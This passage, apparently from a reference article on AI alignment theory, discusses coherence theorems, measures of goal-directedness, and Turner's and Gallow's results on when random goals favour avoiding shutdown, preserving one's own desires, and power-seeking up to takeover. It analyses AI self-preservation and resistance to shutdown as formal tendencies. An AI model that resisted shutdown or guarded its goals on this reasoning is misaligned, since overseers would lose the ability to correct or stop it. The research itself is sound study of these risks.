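The proof does not need a trader who exploits anyone, so it avoids the usual objection that nobody runs money pumps in real life. Wentworth's earlier *Coherence of Caches and Agents* makes the same point with a circle of food swaps much like the pizza trades, except that nobody charges for them. Wentworth and Lorell add that the theorem holds approximately, since a nearly optimal policy can show reversals only between states that are close in value. The theorem does not yet cover an agent that is uncertain about the current state, and they say that such uncertainty breaks the proof.

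Readers of *A simple toy coherence theorem* found a way to make any behaviour maximise some utility again. One of them imagined a house with a front door and a side door, each leading to the same two prize rooms. A policy that goes to room A from the front and room B from the side shows a reversal. But if the description of the final state includes which door the robot used, "room A from the front" and "room A from the side" are different endings, so paths from different doors never reach the same final state and the reversal disappears. Steven Byrnes put it more generally, saying that if the robot always starts in the same place and only one path leads to each final state, then any path is the best way to reach wherever it ends.

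The real world may, strictly speaking, be like that. The laws of physics preserve information, so a preference never to tell a lie corresponds, in principle, to some extremely complicated preference about the positions of air molecules in 2050. Byrnes regards this as a technicality, because as far as anyone can measure, many paths lead to the same result. He mentions a ledger that records the past. An agent that cares only about the ledger's contents in 2050 could do as it liked for 25 years and then alter the entries. If nobody could alter the ledger, Byrnes would say that the agent really has preferences about the path. That seems right to me as common sense, but it is again a judgment about what counts as a distinct outcome, and the theorem takes that judgment as given.

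A second objection, which Shah made to Yudkowsky's argument, is that someone can accept the whole proof and still doubt that advanced AI systems will care about final states. Wentworth used to answer that developers will train systems to use resources such as money and energy efficiently, because developers care about these resources and can measure them. He now prefers to argue that any system that makes and carries out long-term plans shapes parts of the world that are far away from it in space or time. To do that well, it must behave roughly as if it maximised a utility function over those distant parts. A rock or a twitching robot, by contrast, maximises only functions about its immediate surroundings.

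One reader replied that this only moves the freedom elsewhere, because every system has some distant effects and we can always define a utility function that ranks exactly those effects highest. The reply is correct for a single run. If a robot starts in the kitchen and stays there, its behaviour fits the goal of being in the kitchen, and we would have to see what it does in the hall to learn otherwise. The theorem constrains whole policies, so applying it to a real system requires knowing, or guessing, how the system would act in situations it has not met.

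### The length of the description

Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, so a table that lists a move for each would not fit in any computer. The rules of chess and the instruction to win take up a few pages. Someone who knows that a strong player is trying to win can predict a great deal from those pages, for instance that the player will not leave the queen where a pawn can take it.

Using u_π doesn't shorten the description in this way. We can describe u_π by writing "give 1 if every action matches the following program, and 0 otherwise", followed by the program for π, which is one line longer than the program alone. No description of u_π can be much shorter than the shortest description of π, because we can recover π from any description of u_π by trying each action in turn and keeping the one after which a score of 1 is still possible.

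Ronny Fernandez centred his reply to Shah on this point, arguing that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as maximising expected utility. He imagines sending someone a program that predicts the twitching robot. One version prints "twitch" repeatedly. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement and picks the one with the highest u_π. The second program is far longer and predicts nothing extra. By contrast, you can guess a chess engine's next move much faster by thinking about how to win than by working through its source code by hand. Program lengths depend on the programming language, but switching languages changes them by at most a fixed amount.

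Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a definition that turns this idea into a number. Roughly, it compares the length of the goal with how hard it is to do well by that goal:

score(U) = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as π, according to U) − length(U).

Here the random policy comes from a random program, with shorter programs more likely, and length(U) is in bits and includes the agent's beliefs about its environment. Suppose the goal of winning at chess takes 50,000 bits to write down, and a random program has a 1 in 2^200,000 chance of playing as well as some engine. The score is then 150,000, which is strong evidence that the engine plays to win. For u_π the score is never much above zero. A random program is π with probability at least about 2^(−length(π)), so the first term is at most about length(π), and the second term subtracts at least about that much.

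This works only if the programs have to run in a reasonable time. With unlimited time, "try every line of play and choose one that wins" is a perfect chess policy, and it is barely longer than the goal. A goal is much shorter than the program that produces the behaviour it explains only if good behaviour is hard to compute.

Shah thought that Fernandez's version proved too much, because many people without technical training can best predict their laptops by treating them as though they wanted things, yet have no reason to fear that their laptops will take over the world. Fernandez answered that a mouse should also count as goal-directed without counting as dangerous, and that the danger grows with the power of the optimiser in our best model. The laptop example still shows that which model is best depends on the observer. Kosoy's score avoids this problem because it does not depend on what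 the observer knows. Another reader pointed out a practical limit. To find out whether a goal predicts a system well, we have to compare its predictions with the system's behaviour, and if we can work out the behaviour, we could check directly whether the system deceives people.

A theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) is more damaging, because it concerns agents that make mistakes. To explain such an agent's behaviour, we need both a reward function and a planner, meaning a rule that turns rewards into actions and may do so badly. Many pairs produce the same policy π. Three of them are always available:

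- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing whatever π does;
- a planner that ignores the reward and follows π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a perfectly anti-rational planner, which always does the worst thing it can, with a penalty for doing whatever π does.

Each of these is about a line or two longer than π. Every pair that explains the behaviour must be at least about as long as the shortest description of π, because running the planner on the reward produces π. So no explanation can be much simpler than these three, and preferring simpler explanations cannot identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the true pair to be longer in practice, because it also contains information about which actions were mistakes.

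Suppose the coffee robot often arrives at the café after closing time. It may want coffee and be bad at reading clocks, or it may want a walk and be good at avoiding queues. Its movements could be the same in both cases. To choose between these explanations, we need to assume something about the robot's competence that we can't infer from its behaviour alone. The chess example seemed easy because we assumed that a strong player is trying to win. Fernandez and Kosoy make a similar assumption by considering only agents that do well by their own goals. This assumption is often reasonable, but it is a further requirement beyond simplicity.

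### Scoring behaviour against a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure that allows for mistakes. Like Fernandez, they start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

Their basic example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. To measure how goal-directed it is, we first choose a utility function, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. We then imagine model mice with different levels of skill, β, each choosing a direction with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the model mouse runs at random, and as β grows it runs towards the cheese more reliably. Each of these policies is the most random one that achieves its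 level of success, so using them assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and skill.

Next we look for the β that best predicts the real mouse. The odds of 4 to 1 require exp(2β) = 4, so β is about 0.69. Finally, we compare this model's predictions with those of a coin toss:

MEG = average log-probability under the best model − average log-probability under random choice.

With natural logarithms, the best model gets 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50 and the coin toss gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that runs at random scores 0. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the scores, because the best β halves.

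If we do not know the goal, we can try a class of utility functions and keep the highest score. The triviality objection then returns, because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the class includes all functions of the agent's own actions. On a ten-step errand with two actions per step, any deterministic coffee robot would score 10 × 0.69 = 6.9, whether it fetched coffee or twitched. They avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards variables that leave out the actions, such as the robot's location. Wentworth and Lorell use the same kind of restriction, but theirs gives a yes or no instead of a score. MacDermott and colleagues mention a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had used such a penalty in 2018, in a method that estimates the probability that a system is an agent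 with a goal rather than "just a device".

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a small grid world where an agent walks along the edge of a cliff to a goal square while wind pushes it about. As they replaced more of a good policy's moves with random ones, the score fell towards zero. In another test they enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. But the highest score over all the utility functions they considered stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as though only those squares were its goal. If a designer had rewarded all four squares, inferring the agent's goal from the highest score would have given the wrong answer.

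The measure also does not distinguish between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a target only through some intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. A robot that cares about the state of the world next week will score at least as high for the state of the world tomorrow. This helps with detecting long-range planning early, but a high score for gathering resources would not show that the agent values resources in themselves.

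MEG gives the same score to a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time, since a negative β predicts its behaviour equally well. This is a simple case of Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner. MacDermott and colleagues say one could add a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance, but that would only settle by convention whether the mouse dislikes cheese or is very bad at finding it.

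The choice of variables matters more in practice. An agent that pursues something nobody thought to measure will get a misleadingly low score. The score can also change if we record only whether there is cheese instead of how much. Two policies that differ only in their first move can score very differently if that move takes them to different parts of the world. For these reasons, MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than evidence that there is none.

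Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that no objective measure is possible. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it wants to eat now or later, and whether the protein alone would satisfy it. Each answer gives a different goal, and the behaviour in the maze fits many of them. Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, we need to model how they reason about each other before we can say what either is trying to achieve, and such models soon become too large to compute.

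Their examples show that a score depends on how we model the situation, but this does not make it arbitrary. Once we fix the variables, the environment and the class of utility functions, MEG has a definite value, and the prediction that the mouse will follow the cheese to a new corner can be wrong. The question about protein also has an answer, but finding it takes another experiment.

Behaviour also depends on both a system's goals and its abilities. A robot that never brings coffee may not have that goal, or it may be unable to open the door. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) separates the two by first testing a model on the parts of a task. If the model can take careful measurements when asked to do only that, but takes a single careless one when the measurement is part of a larger job, it is not fully using an ability it has. The tasks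 involve gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans. Everitt and colleagues find that goal-directedness in this sense differs from task performance and is fairly consistent across tasks. But because the instructions give the model its goal, the tests measure how fully it pursues a known goal and would not reveal an unknown one.

### Looking inside the system

The theorem about final states, the description lengths and MEG all take a policy as input, so they give the same result for two systems with the same policy, even if one searches for a way to reach a goal and the other looks its answers up in a table. Dreier instead asked Maurice about an attitude that no choice could show. Grace likewise holds that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so finding a utility function that fits its behaviour does not show that it is coherent.

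Richard Ngo replied to Grace's essay that nobody has said what these internal preferences are. When Grace tries to define a preference, she describes a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is a fact about behaviour. Ngo compares expected utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. One can prove theorems about health points, and they have something to do with real health, but a surgeon trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would have no idea where to start. He thinks we need to understand the concepts, instincts and desires that make up a mind before we can say whether it has goals in a sense that matters.

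Some researchers have begun to look for goal-directedness inside neural networks, for example by training a classifier on internal activations from examples they have already labelled as more or less goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such a classifier depends on whatever idea of a goal was used to label the examples. Their question about cheese and protein also arises here in a new form, since someone has to decide which internal state stands for which goal.

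In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds of evidence. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI, a map of a grid with walls and asked it to walk to a goal square. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect this pattern if the model were trying to reach the goal but limited by skill.

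The researchers then put a key on the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. On another grid, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes. The model picked it up in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71% against 76%). "Reach the goal square" therefore explains most of the model's behaviour, but not its attraction to keys. We could add keys to its utility function or call the detours a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that we cannot choose between the two from the detours alone.

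Evidence from inside the model can help with this. Arghal and colleagues used probes, small networks trained to read information from the model's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. A step that looks wrong on the real grid may therefore be sensible on the grid as the model represents it. In that case the error lies in the model's beliefs, and we don't need to posit a different goal. The probes did not recover a utility function, though, and a great many utility functions are compatible with a map that marks the goal's position.

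## How common power-seeking is among random goals over states, observations and actions

Every deterministic policy maximises some utility function over histories, but some policies might be optimal for far more utility functions than others. If avoiding shutdown were optimal for 99% of utility functions over histories, the triviality objection would do little to weaken the case for instrumental convergence. The AI safety researcher Alexander Turner and several colleagues worked out how to count the utility functions that favour a given behaviour. The result depends heavily on whether the utility functions score states, observation histories or action-observation histories.

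### A lamp and an off switch

The following example is this reference's own, not Turner's, and is small enough to count by hand. A robot first chooses whether to shut down or stay on. Three commands to a lamp follow, each "on" or "off". If the robot stayed on, the commands work, and after each one its screen shows whether the lamp is lit or dark. If it shut down, a log still records three commands, but the lamp stays dark and the screen shows "dead" every time.

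Nothing in this environment is random, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sequences of actions, eight beginning with each first choice. A utility function over final states can distinguish only three results: robot on and lamp lit, robot on and lamp dark, or robot dead. A utility function over observation histories can distinguish nine, because the screen can show eight sequences of "lit" and "dark", or "dead" three times. A utility function over action-observation histories can distinguish all 16, because its input also includes the commands in the log.

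Suppose we give each of these results an independent random value between 0 and 1. Shutting down is the robot's best choice exactly when the most valuable result follows shutdown. Each result is equally likely to be the most valuable, so the probability that shutting down is best equals the fraction of results that follow shutdown.

| What the utility function scores | Results after shutdown | Results after staying on | Probability that shutdown is optimal |
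|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Observation history | 1 | 8 | 1/9 |
| Action-observation history | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

With ten commands instead of three, the second probability would fall to 1/1,025 and the other two would not change.

These figures assume that the values are independent and come from the same distribution, and it is fair to object that nobody's goals are generated that way. According to *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, Turner's earliest theorems had the same limitation, since they covered only rewards distributed independently and identically over states. Turner and colleagues removed the assumption in 2021 by counting goals differently.

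### Counting permuted variants

Any utility function over the three final states assigns each a value, for example 10 to "dead", 5 to "lit" and 0 to "dark". Its permuted variants assign the same three values to the states in every possible order.

| Dead | Lit | Dark | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | stay on |
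| 0 | 10 | 5 | stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six variants, and any three different numbers give the same split. If two values are equal, there are fewer variants and some can be ties. For example, the values 1, 1 and 0 have three variants. Staying on is strictly better in one and ties with shutting down in the other two.

Turner and colleagues say that an option is optimal for most goals if, for every utility function, at least as many of the function's permuted variants strictly favour the option as strictly favour the alternative. They compare the count to a vote among the variants, which the option may tie but must never lose. A further condition, which the lamp example meets, excludes cases where every vote is a tie.

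This is a stronger claim than one about a uniform prior, which averages over all goals and can hide whole families of goals that go the other way. An example from Tarsney, cut down here to three outcomes, shows the difference. A robot must choose between two control panels:

- The first panel lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely.
- The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

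A robot that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 prefers the first panel, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 4/5. A robot that values only one outcome at 1 prefers the second panel, which gives it 3/5 rather than 1/2. Relabelling the outcomes changes neither comparison, so these preferences hold whichever outcomes the robot values at 1.

If we draw the three values independently and uniformly, the first panel is better two times in three. Someone with a uniform prior could say that most goals favour it, even though no variant of the second goal does. On Turner's definition, neither panel is optimal for most goals. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. Agents that are easy to please want protection against a few bad outcomes, while agents that are hard to please want a better chance of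 the few outcomes they like.

When the permutation count gives an answer, that answer also holds for symmetric priors, which give the same probability to all the variants of a utility function. If staying on is at least as good as shutting down in two thirds of every function's variants, then it is at least as good with probability 2/3 or more under every symmetric prior. This includes priors that draw each value independently from a single distribution, and also symmetric priors whose values are strongly correlated.

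The count still gives each variant equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some variants than others, and that designers usually try to choose good reward functions. So a result about "most" variants doesn't predict what designers will choose.

### Power in Markov decision processes

Turner and colleagues applied this method to Markov decision processes in which the reward depends only on the current state. They define the power of a state as the average, over some distribution of reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from there:

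POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can expect from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose the lamp robot gives commands forever, with the reward for each state drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If it is dead, it receives the same reward at every step, which is 1/2 on average. If it is on, it can move to whichever lamp state has the higher reward and stay there. The higher of the two rewards is 2/3 on average, so being on has power 2/3 and being dead has power 1/2.

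Power in this sense depends on the distribution. If the only state that ever carries a reward is "dead", being dead has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore also state their results about power for most permuted variants of the distribution. One state has at least as much power as another for most distributions if we can relabel the states so that everything the agent could do from the second becomes something it could do from the first. In the lamp example, swapping the labels "dead" and "lit" turns "be dead for ever" into "keep the lamp lit for ever", which a working robot can do.

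Few environments have symmetries neat enough for this to work at every discount. A more widely applicable theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Only the states they end up in matter to that average, and they tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of states. Since shutdown usually leads to a single state with no way out, and staying on leads to many others, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, the player can reach thousands of lasting situations by avoiding a nearby ghost but only one by dying, so avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

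The theorem is about where an agent ends up, and it applies to any single state the agent could stay in forever. Such a robot also tends not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room, though it may well pass through. Shutdown is different because the robot cannot leave it. The result also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. If the robot cares only about the next reward, and shutting down and staying on each lead to one next state, then with independent rewards it is equally likely to prefer either.

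An action can lead to more power and still be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet with random rewards the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. The more powerful state can reach every ending that the other can, plus one more, but for most reward functions going through it is a detour.

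The theorems also do not directly show that money or influence is useful for most goals. Turner expects that we will eventually be able to explain such resources in terms of formal power. In a post on coherence, Turner quotes a suggestion from John Wentworth about how this might work. In a strategy game, a player can build, move and destroy many units, but over long periods only a few resource counts affect what is possible later. Players who want to control anything in the distant future will therefore compete for those resources, whatever they want to do with them. This explanation would depend on the structure of the world, whereas the permutation theorems depend on counting options.

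### How the tendency grows with the number of options

The 2021 theorems guarantee only that at least half of the variants favour the larger set of options or are indifferent. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that the guaranteed share rises with the number of options.

The observation histories in the lamp example show how the proof works. Suppose a utility function makes shutdown strictly best, so the history in which the screen reads "dead" three times has the highest value. We can exchange its value with that of any one of the eight lamp histories. Each exchange gives a variant that strictly favours staying on, and no two exchanges, even from different starting functions, give the same variant. So for every variant that strictly favours shutdown, at least eight strictly favour staying on. In general, if the larger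 set contains n separate copies of the smaller one, then at least

n / (n + 1)

of the variants make the larger set at least as good. With n = 8 this is 8/9, which agrees with the probability for independent values.

The agent need not be optimal. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same bound for several other ways of choosing between outcomes by their expected utility, and the six variants in the table above illustrate two of them. A robot that always picks the worst outcome shuts down in the two variants where "dead" has value 0 and stays on in the other four. A robot that picks at random among all outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to stay on in those two variants and is equally likely to stay on or shut down in the other four. The theorem applies only if moving the values around also changes the choice, so it does not cover a robot that shuts down whatever its utility function is.

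The result can reverse if the utility function assigns values to actions. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose the player will die unless it starts by going down the ladder. If the utility function scores only the first action and gives all five actions different values, going down has the highest value in one fifth of the variants. In the other four fifths, the highest-valued action kills the player. If the function instead scores the screen 1,000 steps later, most variants favour survival, because the player can reach many more screens alive than dead. Turner and Tadepalli find tendencies based on actions less worrying than those based on outcomes, but less useful in practice.

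### Random goals over observation histories

Turner extended the theorems beyond Markov decision processes in 2021, after finding that they did not depend on that framework. They apply whenever an agent chooses from a finite set of lotteries over outcomes and maximises expected utility. An outcome can be a complete observation history.

Turner's main example is an agent that sees a black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", meaning that none of its later actions affects what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it keeps control for the remaining 49 steps. With an image of 100 by 100 pixels, it has 10,000 options at each of those steps, and every sequence of flips produces a different sequence of images. So there is one observation history after death and

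10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶

after survival. By the scaling result, for any utility function over observation histories, at most about one permuted variant in 10¹⁹⁶ strictly favours dying. Turner compares this with picking two atoms at random from the universe, which are about 10¹¹⁷ times more likely to be the same atom.

Less drastic losses of control have a similar effect. Suppose flipping the first pixel leaves the agent alive but able to flip only two of the pixels from then on. The restricted agent could still produce 2⁴⁹ observation histories, but the unrestricted agent's histories contain about 10¹⁸¹ separate copies of that set. Under almost every variant, the agent would still do better to keep full control.

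A similar effect occurs in chess programs, as one of Turner's readers pointed out. These programs usually look several moves ahead and score the positions they reach with an evaluation function. When an experimenter replaced the scores with random numbers, programs that looked further ahead consistently beat those that did not. The best random score is more likely to lie on a branch with many positions, so the deeper search favoured moves that left the program more legal moves later. Chess players value this mobility because it helps them whatever they are trying to achieve on the board.

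Turner then compared observation histories with rewards on states, using a four-pixel image. There are 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹, observation histories in which the agent survives. But if an agent maximises its average reward on states for ever, only its final state matters. Turner counts 16 possible final images for a living agent and one for a dead agent, which gives a bound of 16/17. However, each move flips exactly one pixel, so only half of the 16 images are possible after a fixed number of moves, and the bound should be 8/9. Both bounds are far weaker than the one for observation histories.

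### Random goals over action-observation histories

The tendency to survive disappears when the utility function can also depend on the agent's actions. In the lamp example, each of the eight action-observation histories that begin with shutdown is paired with one that begins with staying on and contains the same three commands. For instance, "shut down, on, off, on", where the screen reads "dead" throughout, is paired with "stay on, on, off, on", where the screen shows lit, dark, lit.

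For any history utility u, let u′ be the permuted variant that swaps the values of all such partners. The proof then takes three steps.

1. The highest value available after shutdown under u′ is the highest value available after staying on under u, and the other way round.
2. So if u strictly favours shutting down, u′ strictly favours staying on, and if u strictly favours staying on, u′ strictly favours shutting down.
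3. Exchanging the partners' values a second time gives back u, so this procedure matches each variant that favours one choice with exactly one that favours the other.

Every utility function therefore has exactly as many variants that strictly favour shutting down as variants that strictly favour staying on, so the two preferences are equally likely under any symmetric prior. If the values are independent draws from a continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each preference has probability 1/2.

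The same proof works for any two first actions in a deterministic environment where the agent always has the same number of possible actions, because equally many histories follow each first action. In the pixel environment, the agent that dies goes on "flipping" pixels to no effect, and there are as many possible sequences of useless flips (10¹⁹⁶) as of useful ones. One might dispute the assumption that a dead agent's actions count. Turner expected no interesting convergence in stochastic environments either, but did not prove this.

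The function u_π, which rewards only following the policy π, is an extreme case. In the lamp example, it gives 1 to just one of the 16 possible histories. There are 16 such functions, one for each sequence of actions the robot could perform, and eight of them favour shutting down.

Even a goal that plainly favours staying on has as many variants that favour shutting down as variants that favour staying on. Suppose the robot gets 1 if the lamp is lit at the end and 0 otherwise. Four of the 16 histories end with the lamp lit, so there are 1,820 variants, one for each way of choosing four histories to receive a 1. Of these, 70 strictly favour staying on, 70 strictly favour shutting down, and 1,680 are indifferent. Only two of the 1,820 depend on the final state alone. One rewards the lamp being lit, the other rewards the robot being on with the lamp dark, and both favour staying on. Almost all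 the other variants reward some mixture of commands and screens that can't be described simply in terms of the lamp.

### Strong, moderate and nonexistent convergence

In Turner's summary, instrumental convergence is strong for utility functions over observation histories, moderate for goals based on states, and nonexistent for utility functions over action-observation histories.

The tendency to stay on grows stronger from the smallest of the three classes to the middle one, then vanishes in the largest, so the ranking does not follow class size. Moving from final states to observation histories raises the living robot's possible results from two to eight, while the dead robot still has only one. Adding actions gives the living robot no new results, because its screen already shows what it did, but it raises the dead robot's results from one to eight. If the screen had shown each useless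 command after shutdown, there would have been eight observation histories on each side and no tendency to stay on. As Turner noted, we can turn any history utility into a utility function over observation histories by including the agent's last action in its next observation.

If the values of the 16 action-observation histories are independent, each history is equally likely to be the best. An optimal robot's first choice is therefore like a coin toss, and so is each later command, whatever the robot has done before. Turner concluded that optimal behaviour for such random utilities will "tend to look like random twitching". A random utility over observation histories also makes the lamp commands unpredictable once the robot has decided to stay on, but we can predict that it will stay on and be right eight times in nine.

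Turner took this to suggest that convergent instrumental goals come from caring about observations or states of the world. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Turner described an AI that maximises "on the outcome level" as one that surveys everything it could bring about and grades each result by some rule, and thought very few such rules would avoid a catastrophe. The alternatives Turner had in mind include approval-directed agents, which choose actions by whether an overseer would approve of them instead of optimising what happens later.

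*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner 2022), the doctoral thesis that collects the theorems, makes the broader prediction that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. By Turner's own count, this cannot be right if the possible objectives include all utility functions over histories. The prediction needs to be restricted to objectives over states or observations, and even then it goes well beyond what the theorems show about shutdown. Turner later came to doubt that the theorems reveal much about trained AI systems.

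Tarsney expects agents to keep some tendency to seek power when they also have preferences about their own actions. If we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it seems as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it, so such agents might still favour power on balance. Whether this is right depends on how preferences about actions combine with preferences about results. Suppose we give the three final states in the lamp example independent random values between 0 and 1, then add a random bonus or penalty, each equally likely, for shutting down. The probability that shutdown is optimal rises above 1/3, but it stays below 1/2 unless the bonus or penalty is always large enough to outweigh the final states. If instead every history receives its own independent value, the probability is exactly 1/2. So we need to know both whether an agent has preferences about its actions and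 whether it also has separate preferences about results.

### What coherence tells us about an agent

Shah's construction shows that a coherent agent *can* behave in any way, but coherence might still make some behaviour more likely. In the post on coherence, Turner connects this possibility to the number of permuted variants.

We can permute a preference ordering over lotteries in the same way as a utility function, by relabelling the outcomes. Suppose an agent ranks "dead" above "lit" and "lit" above "dark", and is indifferent between "lit" and an even gamble on the other two. Swapping "dead" and "lit" gives an agent that ranks "lit" above "dead" and "dead" above "dark", and is indifferent between "dead" and an even gamble on the other two. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, each coherent ordering corresponds to a utility function, and relabelling the ordering relabels that function.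 So the share of permuted orderings that favour staying on is the same as the share of permuted utility functions that do.

In the lamp example, suppose we know only that an agent has coherent preferences over observation histories, and we give all permuted variants equal weight. The probability that the agent likes staying on at least as much as shutting down is then at least 8/9. Turner concludes that coherence can be evidence that an agent prefers to stay alive and keep its options open. How strong that evidence is also depends on what we would have expected from an incoherent agent, which the theorems do not cover. But if the coherent preferences are over action-observation histories, the agent is equally likely to prefer shutting down or staying on, and Turner concludes that this kind of coherence is no evidence about what the agent will do.

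Edouard Harris, a reader of the post, found that its original definition applied the relabelling in the wrong direction. Turner corrected it, and the conclusion did not change, because the complete set of variants is the same in either direction. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, thought the result could be important because the debate about goal-directedness had stalled over vague terms. Turner had offered a plausible formal substitute for them, which separates preferences whose variants mostly favour the usual instrumental goals from preferences that lead to essentially random behaviour.

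The stand-in works better for classifying kinds of preferences than for classifying individual agents. A robot that wants the lamp lit at the end also has coherent preferences over action-observation histories, since it can rank every history by its last state. The robot will stay on, and its behaviour will not look random.

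## What the vanishing result assumes

If every action-observation history gets an independent random value, the lamp robot is as likely to shut down as to stay on. Turner's proof assumes that both choices lead to equally many histories, that the robot can bring about whichever history it likes, and that every permuted variant has the same weight. These conditions often fail. Relaxing them can restore the tendency to stay on or create a tendency to shut down. The calculations about the lamp robot below are this reference's own.

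### Commands from a dead robot

Eight histories follow shutdown only because the log keeps recording three commands that no longer have any effect. If the log stops when the robot shuts down, one history follows shutdown and eight follow staying on. With independent random values, shutdown is then best with probability 1/9, the same as for utility functions over observation histories. The probability rises to 2/10 if the log records one command after shutdown, 4/12 if it records two, and 8/16 if it records all three.

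The appropriate count depends on the kind of shutdown we have in mind. In an online discussion of Turner's theorems, a reader proposed adding a log of the agent's actions to an arbitrary environment. The log influences nothing, but it gives every choice equally many continuations. The reader thought it made no sense for such a small addition to destroy the case for instrumental convergence. Turner replied that the log is peculiar because it would keep recording the agent's actions even after an explosion destroyed the agent. A security camera would record no further actions, since a destroyed robot takes none. The reader answered that we could instead imagine a robot that is shut in a box and still chooses commands but cannot influence anything outside.

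Both cases are possible. A robot still makes choices if someone disconnects its motors but leaves its computer running, and its utility function might depend on those choices, whereas cutting the power leaves no further choices to record. People who worry about AI systems resisting shutdown usually mean something closer to the power cut. In that case the count is one history against eight, so shutdown is no longer optimal for half of the permuted variants.

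In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds a similar tendency in agents that can care about everything they do. Gallow models the desires of an agent, Sia, by drawing a random number for each way the world might turn out. In what Gallow calls a grand-world decision, the description of a world includes which act Sia chose, so different acts never lead to the same world. Sia can therefore like or dislike an act for its own sake, as an agent with a history utility can.

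In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can each day take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes and their values are independent draws from the same distribution, the first prize is the best with probability 1/5, so Sia will probably wait. Gallow concludes that random desires favour choices that allow more choices later.

This is compatible with Turner's result because Sia's choices stop when she takes a prize. Suppose she had to keep pressing disconnected buttons afterwards and could care which ones she pressed. With enough buttons, taking today's prize would lead to as many histories as waiting would, and the tendency to wait would disappear.

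Similar reasoning supports one item on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, the preservation of one's own desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. Keeping her desires gets her the better of two outcomes by her present standards, while changing them gets her a single third outcome. If the values of the three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best with probability 2/3. Gallow expects the same to hold in many other decisions, but not all. Sia should change her desires if, for example, she wants only to press the left-hand button as often as possible and pressing the right-hand button would give her a desire that leads to more presses on the left.

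An agent that tends to keep its choices open may not tend to survive. In Gallow's example, Sia chooses between a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. Nearly all the plans she could adopt begin with a round of roulette, so if her desires are random and she settles on a plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play. The lamp robot got both survival and more choices by staying on, but Sia has to risk her survival to get more choices.

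### Results the agent cannot control

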